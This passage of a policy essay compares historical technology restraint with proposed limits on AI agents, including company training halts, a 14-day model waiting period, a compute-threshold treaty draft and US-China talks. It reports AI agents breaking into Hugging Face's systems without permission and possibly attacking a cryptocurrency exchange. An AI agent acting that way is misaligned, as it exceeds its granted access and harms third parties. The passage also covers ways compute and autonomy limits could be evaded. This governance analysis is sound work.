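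Marketing is a more plausible motive for the essays than for the halts. Publishing an essay costs a company almost nothing, but moving 150 engineers and stopping new features delays products it could sell. OpenAI's second halt also drew attention to the failure of protections it had announced a month earlier, which was bad publicity for a company about to offer shares.

But a company that cared only about profit might have halted too. Customers are unlikely to trust agents that attack other companies, and a developer that cannot contain its own agents risks lawsuits and new regulation. Either safety or profit would give a company reason to stop and make repairs after a serious accident, so the halts that followed accidents are weak evidence about which motive mattered more.

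Anthropic's November delay is a better test of motive because the company was not responding to an accident. The motives still overlap, since securing a model's weights keeps them from criminals and also protects the company's most valuable property. The alignment work and the 14-day wait are harder to explain by commercial interest, so they are the best evidence that Anthropic was giving something up for safety, though the wait is short and experimental.

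OpenAI's and Anthropic's other actions suggest that their willingness to slow down was limited, and Axios wrote that "neither is stopping". OpenAI gave Astra to selected organizations on September 3, less than four weeks after announcing that Astra might have critical hacking abilities. It held its developer conference on September 29, during its second halt. In *Research acceleration*, also published that September, it kept its target of building an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 in the same month that it delayed its next model.

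Google, Meta and xAI signed the White House accord but are not publicly known to have halted any training in response to the break-in. Amodei estimates that the best Chinese models are rarely more than six to 12 months behind. A commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) defended Anthropic's refusal to stop alone. If Anthropic believes there is an 80% chance that things go well when it leads and only a 60% chance when someone else does, the commenter argued, dropping out makes disaster more likely. The argument holds if the estimates are right, but every company in a race has a reason to believe that it is the safest one to win.

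### What outsiders can verify

Outsiders can detect some accidents more easily than restraint. An agent that attacks another company may leave traces on computers its developer does not control, but a training run that never starts leaves no such traces. In September the research firm Transluce found evidence that an OpenAI agent might have tried to hack a cryptocurrency exchange on September 19 and 20. OpenAI had not reported the possible attack.

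Readers of Amodei's November essay asked whether the pretraining delay was real. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post suggested that Anthropic might have finished pretraining one group of models and moved on to the next stage, as it would have done anyway. Another answered that after such a public statement, an employee would probably expose a fake delay. That may well be true of an outright lie, but employees might disagree about whether the company would otherwise have started pretraining in November, and how much it gave up by delaying depends on that.

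Published reports are of limited use because the company writes them. Anthropic's model reports run to hundreds of pages, but *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) quotes Amodei's admission that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Anthropic also keeps a public list of safety goals with target dates. In October it announced that, by its own assessment, it had met its goal for internal red-teaming ahead of the January 2027 deadline.

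Independent investigators have had some access. Two outside organizations published analyses of the Hugging Face attack, and one of them, METR, agreed to review Anthropic's incidents. These reviews cover particular past failures, so they cannot show whether a company is keeping a current promise to slow down.

If embedded evaluators could see how Anthropic uses its computers, they could establish whether the company was ready to start pretraining in November, what its computers did instead, and whether researchers kept to the 14-day wait. Anthropic had begun working with some evaluators by the end of that month, but it invited them voluntarily, and no federal law yet requires its competitors to do the same.

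## What separates restraint that lasted from restraint that collapsed?

Restraint has lasted mainly where the people able to break it had little to gain for themselves and agreed that the technology was dangerous. Other supposed causes, such as a small number of actors or a clear line, helped in some cases and failed in others. This conclusion is tentative because there are few cases and researchers have picked them in ways that can mislead.

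### How the comparative studies chose their cases

Maas has gathered the largest collection, about 160 candidate cases of technologies that people delayed, abandoned or never built. Each has a subjective rating for how strong the restraint was and how well it would transfer to advanced AI, and many still need more research. Maas's essay on Verfassungsblog defines the subject broadly enough to include cases that had nothing to do with caution. For centuries, nobody in England pursued mechanized sawmills because of a mistaken belief that Parliament had outlawed them. Other cases were deliberate, such as countries' decisions to abandon most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programs they undertook or considered. Maas thinks restraint was easier when a technology needed many steps before anyone could profit from it, when a single institution controlled it, or when the public disliked it.

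The research group AI Impacts looks for technologies that people had incentives to pursue but didn't, by brainstorming, asking around and searching the literature. Its *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists about a dozen cases it has not investigated and three it has: solar geoengineering, nuclear power and vaccine challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers. Korzekwa (2023), in *What we’ve learned so far from our technological temptations project*, concludes that social norms can hold back even valuable technologies, especially when regulators enforce those norms, and that scientists have the most influence early in a technology's development.

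AI Impacts collects only cases where restraint succeeded, so its cases are not enough to determine what separates success from failure. There may have been strong norms against all three technologies, but there may also have been strong norms against many others that spread anyway.

*Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024), a study for the research organization RAND, avoids this problem by including a failure. It compares nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering. Vermeer chose these four mainly because influential people were already proposing similar governance for AI, and partly because they differ from one another.

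Encryption is the case where restraint collapsed. The US government classified strong encryption products as munitions and restricted their export. In 1979 the National Security Agency began talks that led academics to accept some security review of their research. That agreement dissolved as banks and online businesses came to need encryption, and the government dropped most of its export controls within a few years of a 1996 National Academies report that criticized them. The controls very likely slowed the spread of strong encryption, but determined users still got it, and American companies lost sales to foreign competitors.

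*To Build or Not to Build?* (Chappidi and Singh, 2026) examines why organizations abandon AI systems or decide not to build them. That question is narrower than the one in this section, because a company can drop one system and build another with the same technology.

These researchers disagree even when they cite the same facts. Vermeer considers the slow spread of nuclear weapons a clear success, because dozens of countries could have acquired them and only ten have. AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* gives almost the same count but calls the evidence mixed.

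Vermeer and Korzekwa also disagree about causes. Vermeer argues that effective controls focus on physical things, such as nuclear material, because knowledge and software are much harder to contain. Korzekwa gives more weight to norms. The biological cases suggest that speculative risks can produce a strong consensus, which Vermeer doubts. The 1974 letter on recombinant DNA acknowledged that the risk was only potential, and the risk from mirror bacteria is also speculative because nobody has ever made one.

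### The cases side by side

In the table, "held" means the restraint is still in place with no serious known breach. "Held for a time" means people complied and later resumed the work, as planned in the 1974 case. "Partly held" means the restraint had large gaps or a known breach, and "collapsed" means the governments or companies it was meant to stop went ahead. The ratings are judgments, and several are close calls.

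| Case | Capable actors | Cost of entry | Commercial or military pull | Clarity of the line | Chance of detecting a breach | Chokepoint | Exit condition | Expert agreement | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission secrecy, 1939–40 | Several laboratories | Low | Very strong | Clear | High | Journals, from 1940 | When safe to print | Low at first | Partly held |
| Hydrogen bomb advice, 1949 | Two countries | Very high | Very strong | Clear | High | The president | None, or failure of a joint pledge | Split | Collapsed |
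| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Few laboratories | Low for specialists | Weak at first | Clear | Low | Enzyme suppliers, NIH | Better evidence or adequate containment | High | Held for a time |
| Bird flu pause, 2012 | Few laboratories | High | Weak | Clear | Low | Funders | 60 days, later extended | Split on the danger | Held for a time |
| Gain-of-function appeal, 2014 | Few laboratories | High | Weak | Vague | Low | Federal funding | Study of risks and benefits | Split | Partly held |
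| Gene-edited babies, 2015 on | Many clinics | Low | Moderate | Clear | Moderate | Weak | Safety and public agreement | High on "not yet" | Partly held |
| Autonomous weapons, 2015 on | Many | Falling | Strong | Vague | Low | None | None | Fairly high | Collapsed |
| Police facial recognition, 2018 on | Many | Low | Strong | Clear but easy to avoid | Low | None | Often a new law | Mixed | Partly held |
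| GPT-2, 2019 | More than five groups | About $50,000 | Weak | Clear | High | None | Little sign of misuse | Split | Held for a time |
| Six-month AI pause, 2023 | Few companies | Very high | Very strong | Fairly clear | Low | Chips, unused | Six months | Split | Collapsed |
| Mirror bacteria, 2024 on | None yet | $500 million or more | Very weak | Clear for the organism | Moderate | Funders | Evidence of safety | High | Held |
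| Fully autonomous agents, 2025 | Many | Low | Very strong | Vague | Low | Weak | None | Split | Collapsed |
| AI companies' own halts, 2026 | Two companies | Very high | Very strong | Clear to insiders | Low | Each company's leaders | Companies' own tests | Growing | Held for a time |
| Large-scale solar geoengineering | Mostly large countries | $1–10 billion a year | Large but hard to capture | Clear | High | Research funding | More research | Most opposed | Held |

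### Few actors and high costs

Having few actors helps restraint last only when each is already inclined to hold back. A small group can agree more easily and has fewer possible defectors, which fits the pauses on recombinant DNA and bird flu research. But only two countries were in a position to build a hydrogen bomb soon, and both built one despite the enormous cost. If each of two countries is independently 90% likely to go ahead, there is a 99% chance that at least one will.

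High costs exclude amateurs but don't stop a government or company that badly wants the technology. The 2023 pause letter addressed a few companies that could afford to train the largest models, and they ignored it. Many fertility clinics could try to edit an embryo at modest cost, yet He Jiankui is the only person publicly known to have made gene-edited babies.

### Clear lines and visible breaches

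The norm against starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo was clear, but He Jiankui violated it anyway. Its clarity helped more afterward, because there was little dispute about what he had done, so scientists could condemn him and a court could convict him. In the Wuhan dispute, the two sides never agreed on what counted as a breach.

None of the three calls with a vague line held in full. A clear line may therefore be necessary for lasting restraint, but it is not sufficient, because restraint on the hydrogen bomb collapsed despite having one. Mirror bacteria could become another test, because researchers agree that the finished organism should not be built but agree much less about the steps toward it.

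The chance of catching a breach explains less than one might expect about which restraint lasted. The 1974 moratorium had no inspections, yet most scientists observed it. Other countries could probably have detected a hydrogen bomb test, but this would have been useful only under a joint pledge, which Truman did not seek before going ahead. Detection probably matters most when rivals have agreed to stop and each fears that the other will cheat. Few of the calls in the table led to such an agreement, so the table is a poor test of this idea.

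### Chokepoints and exit conditions

Most of the disputed virus research in the United States depended on federal funding, so the government could stop it by cutting off the money. The government's biosecurity board could only give advice, but the Federation of American Scientists' *Dual Use Research* notes that scientists who refused to follow it could lose funding. The government used its control of funding to stop projects in 2014 and again in 2025. Those decisions did not settle which experiments were too dangerous, because a funder can refuse to pay without persuading anyone, and the next administration can change the rules.

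A chokepoint lets one decision largely determine whether a technology is built, but that decision can go either way. Truman could have stopped the American hydrogen bomb, but he approved it. *The Closing Window* (2026) proposes creating a chokepoint for AI by moving large clusters of chips into monitored data centers, but governments would still have to choose to restrict what happens there.

Exit conditions can make restraint easier to accept, but they don't seem to make it last. The pause letter asked for a definite six-month pause and failed. The two restraints that have held, on mirror bacteria and solar geoengineering, have some of the vaguest exit conditions in the table, since nobody has said exactly how much evidence would be enough to lift them.

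### Agreement among the people who would do the work

Vermeer attributes the different outcomes of the recombinant DNA and gene-editing moratoria mainly to how much the people involved agreed. The microbiologists of 1974 were a small community with a shared view of the risks, and they discussed only technical safety questions. Heritable gene editing involved more people, more money and ethical questions that were much harder to settle.

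Agreement among experts is not enough to sustain restraint if somebody else makes the decision. Thousands of AI researchers signed the letter against autonomous weapons, and all eight advisers at the 1949 meeting opposed the hydrogen bomb, but armies and presidents did not need their consent. By contrast, many of the people who called for restraint on recombinant DNA in 1974, and later on mirror bacteria, would otherwise have done the work themselves.

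Even when a field broadly agrees on restraint, one person can refuse to go along. He Jiankui went ahead with gene-edited babies after his own field had condemned the idea. Broad agreement probably reduces the number of breaches. That may be enough for edited babies, but it would not be for an organism that could spread around the world.

Korzekwa suggests a memorable accident as another cause. Opponents of nuclear power still cite the 2011 disaster at Fukushima in Japan, though Korzekwa is unsure whether such events create opposition or just give opponents a good example. The break-in at Hugging Face clearly prompted OpenAI's first halt in 2026. But restraint does not require an accident, since none preceded the calls about recombinant DNA or mirror bacteria.

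### Does restraint last only where the prize is small?

A simpler explanation is that people hold back when they have little to gain. This fits the table better than any other single cause. In all four cases where restraint collapsed, there were strong commercial or military incentives to build the technology. In the seven cases where the gains were weaker or hard to capture, restraint never collapsed, although it held only for a time in three and only in part in two.

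It may even explain the most admired case, the Asilomar conference. Accounts of the conference do not support its reputation for self-sacrifice, according to *The Contestation of Tech Ethics* (2021). Most microbiologists gave up a few kinds of experiment for seven months and then helped write the rules under which they resumed.

But some restraints have lasted even when abandoning them offered large gains. Germany closed its last nuclear power plants in April 2023, although energy prices had risen after Russia invaded Ukraine. AI Impacts estimates that by restricting nuclear power, some countries forgo $1 billion to $10 billion a year and fail to save thousands of lives. European governments also stopped approving new genetically modified crops in the late 1990s, against the wishes of large seed companies.

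These limits came more from public opposition and government decisions than from scientists' appeals. The officials who imposed them did not have to give up the profits themselves. Korzekwa describes a similar situation in medical regulation, where officials are blamed if something they approve goes badly but get little credit if it goes well. Excessive caution of this kind can lead to many deaths. Challenge trials might have made COVID-19 vaccines available more than a month earlier, but researchers ran the first one only after regulators had approved several vaccines.

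The explanation that restraint lasted because there was little to gain therefore works best when the people who would profit from a technology also decide whether to use it. Decision-makers who would not profit can refuse a technology even when others stand to gain much more from it.

### Solar geoengineering, the hard case

Solar geoengineering looks like the best evidence against the small-prize explanation, because its potential benefits are enormous. The most discussed method, stratospheric aerosol injection, sprays tiny particles into the upper atmosphere to reflect some sunlight back into space. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023) estimates that this could stop or reverse global warming for $1 billion to $10 billion a year in direct costs. The benefits might be $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by mid-century.

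Side effects of solar geoengineering might include shifts in rainfall, damage to the ozone layer and lower output from solar panels. AI Impacts puts the worldwide indirect costs at about $100 billion a year or less. Even with those included, the estimated benefits are at least nine times the costs. But the benefits may be smaller than estimated. Breakthrough Journal's *Why I Oppose Solar Geoengineering* argues that wealth, technology and infrastructure protect people from much of the harm that climate extremes would otherwise do.

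Before 2006, a taboo among scientists kept publication on geoengineering down to one or two papers a year. O'Callaghan (2026), in *'It's extremely controversial'*, quotes the climate scientist Jessica Wan, who explains that people saw geoengineering as a deterrent to cutting emissions. The climate scientist Paul Crutzen broke the taboo in 2006, and by 2009 researchers were publishing more than 50 papers a year.

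The resistance then moved to outdoor experiments. In 2011 a British project called SPICE planned to test a way of delivering particles by spraying water from a tethered balloon. The researchers postponed the test that September, more than 50 organizations signed a letter against the project, and the team canceled it in 2012. The lead scientist attributed the cancellation to a possible conflict of interest over a patent application, so the protest may not have been decisive.

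Opponents had a clearer effect on SCoPEx, a Harvard project to release a small quantity of particles and study how they behaved. In 2021 its researchers planned a balloon flight in northern Sweden to test equipment, without releasing any particles. The Saami Council, which represents Indigenous people in the region, and Swedish environmental groups objected. The project's advisory committee put the flight on hold about a month later, and Harvard ended the project in 2024.

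In 2022 the startup Make Sunsets went ahead and released balloons in Mexico, each carrying less than 10 grams of sulfur. That was far too little to affect the climate, and the Mexican government responded by announcing a ban.

Opposition to experiments can sustain itself. Korzekwa points out that people object to outdoor tests because nobody has shown the technology is safe, but that evidence is missing partly because opponents have blocked the tests. Large countries are then unwilling to use a method nobody has tried.

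The case is less hard than it looks, though, because no single actor could collect most of the benefits. A coastal city could build levees for the same money or less. The largest oil companies earn enough to pay for geoengineering, but they would gain little and might face a backlash. AI Impacts thinks a large country is most likely to act, and puts its net gain at roughly $10 billion a year, only 0.1% to 1% of the estimated global benefit. The Salata Institute's *Who could afford to geoengineer the planet?* (2026) reports a finding that rogue players are unlikely to take control of the climate.

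Korzekwa says the biggest reason to doubt that the three AI Impacts cases show strong resistance to temptation is this uncertainty about who would gain. Geoengineering is also not yet urgent, because it would take effect within months or years and the worst damage from warming is still to come. The lack of deployment is therefore weak evidence that norms can restrain people who stand to gain a lot. The lack of experiments is stronger evidence, because small tests would have cost little and scientists wanted to do them.

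The norm may soon become harder to maintain. Young (2026), in *Stardust has raised $75m to develop sunlight-reflecting particles*, reports that the startup hopes to sell its technology to governments, which gives it a direct financial interest in deployment. Heatmap News' *Geoengineering’s Closed-Door Coming-Out Party in Iceland* (2026) describes a private meeting of researchers, advocates and funders. According to Lazard (2026), in *Planetary Power*, governments and companies increasingly seem to want these technologies for strategic advantage. But Kushnir (2026), in *Decision-Making on Sunlight Reflection Technology Needs Measurement*, notes that the world has not decided whether to use them and argues any decision would require better measurement tools.

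### How much fourteen cases can show

The two causes of lasting restraint that hold up best under these tests are that whoever makes the decision has little to gain from the technology, and that the people who could build it agree it is dangerous. They are hard to separate, because people agree more easily that something is dangerous when they would gain little from it. The strongest evidence that agreement matters separately is that some of the scientists who warned about mirror bacteria had wanted to make them. Clear lines and chokepoints seem to help once somebody with authority wants restraint, but they don't make anyone want it.

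The evidence for the small-prize explanation is weaker than it looks. Seven of the fourteen cases faced strong or very strong pull, and all four collapses were among them. If pull made no difference, the chance of this pattern would be about 3.5%, because only 35 of the 1,001 ways to choose four cases from fourteen take all four from those seven.

But the table has eight columns of possible causes. If each independently had a 3.5% chance of matching the outcomes this well by luck, the chance that at least one would is about 25%. One could also reasonably mark autonomous weapons "partly held", because armies have not yet used them in large numbers. That would leave only three collapses and raise the 3.5% to almost 10%.

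Anyone rating these cases already knows how they ended, and may remember the potential gains from a technology as small because nobody pursued them. The ratings also depend on definitions. Vermeer rates genetic engineering in the Asilomar period as having no dual use, treating biological weapons as a separate subject. Someone who counted the Soviet Union's secret biological weapons program would rate genetic engineering differently.

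The cases are not independent either. Six concern AI, and some companies and researchers appear in several. The campaigners of 2014 and 2015 also deliberately imitated the earlier Asilomar case.

In 1946 the United States offered, under the Baruch Plan, to give up its atomic bombs once international controls were in place, and the Soviet Union refused. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) finds that researchers draw different lessons from this episode. Some take it as a warning that rivals will reject any plan that preserves one country's lead. Others are encouraged that governments seriously considered such a radical proposal.

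A better test would start with a long list like Maas's and add technologies that spread despite organized opposition. Researchers could then use documents written at the time to rate the potential gain from each technology, the number of actors and the other causes, without knowing how each case turned out.

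## Could restraint on autonomous agents last?

Restraint on all autonomous agents probably could not last. The companies that would have to hold back make money from agents, and anyone with a capable model can build one. Narrower limits have a better chance of lasting, especially limits on what agents may control and on training more powerful models, which takes thousands of scarce chips.

### How agents compare with the earlier cases

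In the earlier cases, restraint lasted mainly where the people making the decision had little to gain from the technology and the people able to build it agreed that it was dangerous. Companies deciding whether to build autonomous agents have much to gain. Karpf notes that Anthropic has boasted of a potential market worth $30 trillion. If one company withdrew its agents, the main effect would be that it lost business to competitors.

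The people building AI agents agree more about restraining the use of agents to automate AI development than about restraining agents in general. Over a thousand employees of AI companies have asked for ways to slow automated AI development, and the head of Anthropic wants a legal limit on its speed. They did not ask anyone to stop making agents that write ordinary software.

A ban on autonomy would also be hard to define, because autonomy comes in degrees. If a law let agents run for no more than an hour without a person's approval, a company could string together hundreds of one-hour sessions, with a busy user approving each one unread. A limit on what an agent can access would be easier to define, because whether an agent can send commands to a power station is a yes-or-no question.

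Limiting access to chips would restrict training much more than it would restrict agents. According to *The Closing Window*, a frontier model may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. To turn that model into an agent, a programmer writes software that repeatedly passes the model's instructions to other programs and returns the results to the model. This software needs no special hardware beyond what the model already runs on.

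Outsiders would also struggle to notice a breach. When a company uses agents in its own research, the records stay on its own computers, and so do most records of what its customers' agents do.

### Four possible limits

Mitchell and colleagues do not want developers to build any fully autonomous agents. Governments or companies could instead limit the training of very large models, AI systems that automate AI research, or agents in particular settings.

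| What the limit covers | Who would have to comply | What inspectors could check | What would end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| All fully autonomous agents | Every developer, and anyone who has downloaded a capable model | Products on sale, but little private use | Mitchell and colleagues name no condition |
| Agents in specified settings | Operators of power grids, weapons and similar systems | What the agent can connect to, and records of its actions | A record of safe trials in that setting |
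| AI that automates AI research | A few leading companies at first | Company computer logs, with access from inside | A fixed period, or evidence that people can still control the research |
| Training above a compute threshold | Owners of large chip clusters, and their governments | Where chips are and what they are running | Agreement that stronger models would be safe |

Judging by the record, limits on agents in specified settings are the most likely to last. A regulator who forbids agents to control a power station without human approval gives up no profit and would share the blame for a blackout. The operator loses some savings but can still use agents for other work. Armies are a harder case because they both decide whether to limit agents and stand to gain from using them. Such limits also govern only the access that people grant, and OpenAI's agents entered Hugging Face's systems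 without permission.

A limit on automating AI research would address the danger that most worries the builders, and at first only a few companies would have to comply. But companies would also be most tempted to break this limit, since one that automates its research may pull ahead of everyone else. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported in November that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as quickly as a year earlier, despite its chief executive's calls to slow down. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Google DeepMind credited self-improvement for a leap in its Gemini models that same month.

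A compute threshold is the easiest of the four to check, because large clusters of chips are expensive and use a lot of power. Governments would have to enforce it, and it would affect agents only indirectly, by limiting the models that run them.

### A waiting period, worked through

Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, complains that nobody knows what pacing would mean in practice. A waiting period is one version specific enough to test with numbers. Anthropic waits 14 days before using a new model in capability research, but its CEO, Amodei, recommended 60 to 90 days, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

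A hypothetical company has just finished training its first model. Before that, the research for each new model took 120 days. Each new model doubles the speed of research. If we ignore training time and other delays, and researchers can use each model immediately, the second model arrives after 60 days, the third 30 days later and the fourth 15 days after that. If researchers have to wait to use the newest model, they must rely on older ones in the meantime.

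| Length of wait | Second model | Third model | Fourth model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Day 60 | Day 90 | Day 105 |
| 14 days | Day 67 | Day 104 | Day 126 |
| 60 days | Day 90 | Day 150 | Day 180 |
| 90 days | Day 105 | Day 165 | Day 210 |

A 14-day wait increases the time until the fourth model arrives by a fifth, while a 90-day wait doubles it. If a new model makes research *s* times as fast, a short wait of *w* days delays each model by *w* × (1 − 1/*s*) days, because researchers keep working at the old speed during the wait. When *s* is 2, a 14-day wait causes a seven-day delay. If each model sped up research by only 10%, the delay would be little more than one day. The rule therefore causes little delay while AI contributes little to research, but a substantial delay once AI starts to speed up its own development.

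The actual time lost today is probably well under seven days. The Straits Times reports that METR found Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. That speedup comes from all the AI Anthropic's researchers use, so the extra speedup from each new model is presumably smaller.

None of these waits stops the acceleration. Even with a 90-day wait, the third model takes 60 days and the fourth takes 45. To hold the pace steady, the company would have to keep lengthening the wait as its models improved. Constantin reports that Amodei called the 14-day wait an experiment that may be extended.

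To comply, the company would have to keep the new model away from both its researchers and the agents working for them. Embedded evaluators could check this, but some judgments would be difficult. The company might say that a model doesn't advance the frontier, or use an unfinished version before training officially ends. Some research also makes models safer while speeding up work on the next one, such as building a tool that finds mistakes in training code.

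An evaluator who found a clear breach might still be unable to stop it. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors inside banks, but Karpf (2026) points out in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that bank regulators are effective only because the government can impose serious penalties. An evaluator invited by a company can publish a report, which may embarrass the company but does not force it to stop.

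The wait has an unusually clear exit condition. It ends after a set number of days, whether or not anyone agrees that the model is safe, so it cannot become a ban by default. But the company does not have to learn anything during those days. A stricter rule would end the wait only when evaluators had finished a specified set of tests, though this could lead to disputes over whether they were taking too long.

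Competition limits how long one company can wait. In the example, a rival that started level and did not wait would be 21 days ahead by the fourth model if the wait were 14 days, and 105 days ahead if it were 90. The leading American companies are so close together that a 90-day wait could erase one company's whole lead. This may be why Anthropic chose a much shorter wait than its chief executive recommends. A law that bound every American company would remove this problem between them, but they would still face competition from companies abroad.

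### The treaty proposal of November 2025

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty based on a compute threshold. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that considers human extinction the default outcome if anyone builds superintelligence soon. The United States and China would lead the agreement and press other countries to join.

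The draft measures training in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic.

| Size of training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Approved methods only, with written permission from American and Chinese inspectors on site |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned, with possible exemptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars |

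Further training of an existing model would have a lower limit of 10²³ FLOP. These limits are strict enough that nobody could train a new model on the scale of DeepSeek's R1, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, without an exemption.

To enforce the limits, governments would locate existing AI chips and track new ones. Any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility. Running at half its theoretical speed, a cluster of 16 H100s would take about two weeks to perform 10²² operations and four years to perform 10²⁴. Someone with a small hidden cluster could therefore easily break the lower limit but would need years to break the upper one.

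That protection would weaken as researchers found more efficient training methods. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given ability level falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP today would take 10²² in just over four years. The draft therefore also restricts research that would make general AI more capable or help people evade monitoring. Officials would interview researchers, protect whistleblowers and gather intelligence. Scher and colleagues think this is practical because probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills.

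The treaty's restrictions might last for decades. Possible conditions for lifting them include a years-long record of solving alignment problems, an established consensus that the methods work, and strong controls on misuse. The United States and China would both have to agree to major changes, so either could keep the limits in place after the other was ready to lift them. This makes it harder to abandon the treaty in haste, but it could also delay ending the treaty once it is no longer needed.

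The draft is less restrictive for agents than it sounds. People could go on running existing models, and its definition of the methods used to create frontier models excludes prompting and other techniques that don't change the model. Programmers could probably keep making today's agents more useful with better software. Customers would therefore lose less, but the draft does nothing about agents that can already break into other companies' computers.

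Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for such a treaty does not exist, and that the treaty would give up America's lead, risk exposing secrets and hurt financial markets. They propose reaching it in stages, starting with measures to build confidence between governments.

### Could governments lose the ability to impose limits?

In August 2026 another MIRI paper, *The Closing Window*, argued that governments might want such limits later but no longer be able to impose them. Chips might spread too widely to track, or training might need so little computing power that small hidden clusters are enough. Somebody might build a dangerous model before the limits exist. Governments might also come to depend on AI too heavily to restrain it, or refuse to let rivals inspect their data centers.

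Some of these changes are reversible. Two governments that distrust each other this year may cooperate later, but nobody can undo the discovery of a cheaper way to train models. Deleting a dangerous model might not help either, because its developer could not prove that every copy was gone. Training normally leaves many copies on different machines, and the largest open models, at about one terabyte, fit on an ordinary hard drive.

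Nobody knows how quickly restraint is becoming harder to maintain. *The Closing Window* cites estimates that the computing needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three to 60 each year. An ability that now requires 10²⁴ FLOP would require 10²² in a little over one year at the faster rate, or in about four years at the slower rate.

AI systems that automate AI research would be a more immediate problem. Restrictions on human researchers achieve little if software can do the same research, so governments would also have to monitor how people run such models. Scher and colleagues wanted development to stop before anyone built such a system. Constantin reports that Anthropic says it has met its own threshold for AI dramatically speeding up its research, so it may already be too late for that. A treaty negotiated now would probably have to cover the use of the strongest existing models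 as well as the training of new ones.

*The Closing Window* recommends preparations short of a halt. Governments would track chips, require new ones to report their location, and encourage small buyers to rent computing power from large data centers. They would also keep chip production concentrated in a few places and pay for research on monitoring. These steps would help even a government that wanted only modest safety rules.

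The argument is more persuasive for these preparations than for the early halt that Scher and colleagues want. If nobody can tell where the point of no return is, it makes sense to take precautions that require little sacrifice. But that point might also be years away, so the uncertainty alone cannot justify the much greater sacrifice of stopping now.

### Would China stop too?

The most common objection is that American restraint would give China the lead. Scher and colleagues partly agree. In 2025 they estimated that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. They also estimated that a pause by both countries would last only a couple of years before someone else caught up, unless the two countries enforced it worldwide.

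Lifland, Halstead and colleagues reply in *How to pace the US frontier* (2026) that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones. Chinese developers train their models partly on the outputs of American models, and a US slowdown would leave them with worse models and methods to copy or steal. This is a good reason to expect China's progress to slow somewhat, but not a reason to expect it to stop, because Chinese companies also do their own research and the effect would shrink as they caught up.

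A joint limit would avoid the problem, and the United States and China have begun to talk. In September 2026 they announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", due to meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). They also agreed to set up a channel for AI safety (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). On November 19, Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen and agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI (BigGo Finance, *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*, 2026). Just before the meeting, the United States tightened its limits on exports of advanced chips to China.

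The most specific point concerned military decisions that use AI. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in them (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). But neither side has explained how this would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

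These talks make a narrow agreement about particular settings look possible. They are weak evidence that a treaty on training is feasible, because nothing the leaders announced would limit training or admit inspectors. *The Closing Window* cites the START treaties as a hopeful precedent, since the United States and the Soviet Union allowed intrusive inspections of their nuclear sites despite deeply distrusting each other. But both countries already had large arsenals by then, whereas a treaty on AI would require the leading country to stop while it was still ahead.

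### What about models that anyone can download?

Open weights make a ban on agents nearly impossible to enforce. People who have downloaded a capable model can turn it into an agent on hardware they own or rent, and no government can retrieve all the copies.

A limit on training would still slow the spread of more capable agents, because somebody has to train every open model before releasing it. If the 2025 draft came into force, today's open models would stay in circulation, but training stronger ones would require large clusters that inspectors could find. The limit wouldn't stop the spread entirely, because a group could still improve an existing model in secret. Sixteen H100 chips running at half speed could perform 10²³ operations, the draft's ceiling for further training, in about five months.

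### Do defenders need agents?

Agents can also protect people, for example by finding software flaws before attackers do. Amodei expects AI to be among the best defenses against AI that others build carelessly or use maliciously. If responsible companies were the only ones to hold back, attackers might end up with the better agents.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) is pessimistic about relying on defense because some technologies, such as biological weapons, seem much easier to use than to defend against. Scher and colleagues add that even where defenders eventually win, attackers may get the tools before defenders have strengthened their systems. That work can be slow, as it was for the volunteers who could not keep up with Anthropic's reports of software flaws.

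Both sides are partly right, because the effect on defenders depends on the kind of limit. A ban on agents would take a useful tool from law-abiding defenders and leave it with criminals. A worldwide limit on training would let defenders keep the agents they have and make it harder for attackers to get stronger ones.

### Who would hold the power?

A treaty strict enough to work would give governments a great deal of power. Under the 2025 draft, American and Chinese inspectors could each veto a medium-sized training run in any member country, and officials would monitor individual researchers. A government could use the same powers against political opponents or foreign competitors.

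Scher and colleagues reply that the current path is much worse, because the first superintelligence might give unrivaled power to whoever controls it, possibly as few as one to ten people. The comparison is less one-sided than they suggest, since Barnett and Scher rated an international halt and today's light regulation as having the same medium risk of locking in a bad regime. They rated a halt better on misuse, war and loss of control. Governments could reduce the danger by defining the inspectors' powers narrowly and publishing their decisions, but the two leading countries would still have more say than anyone else.

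### What would delay cost?

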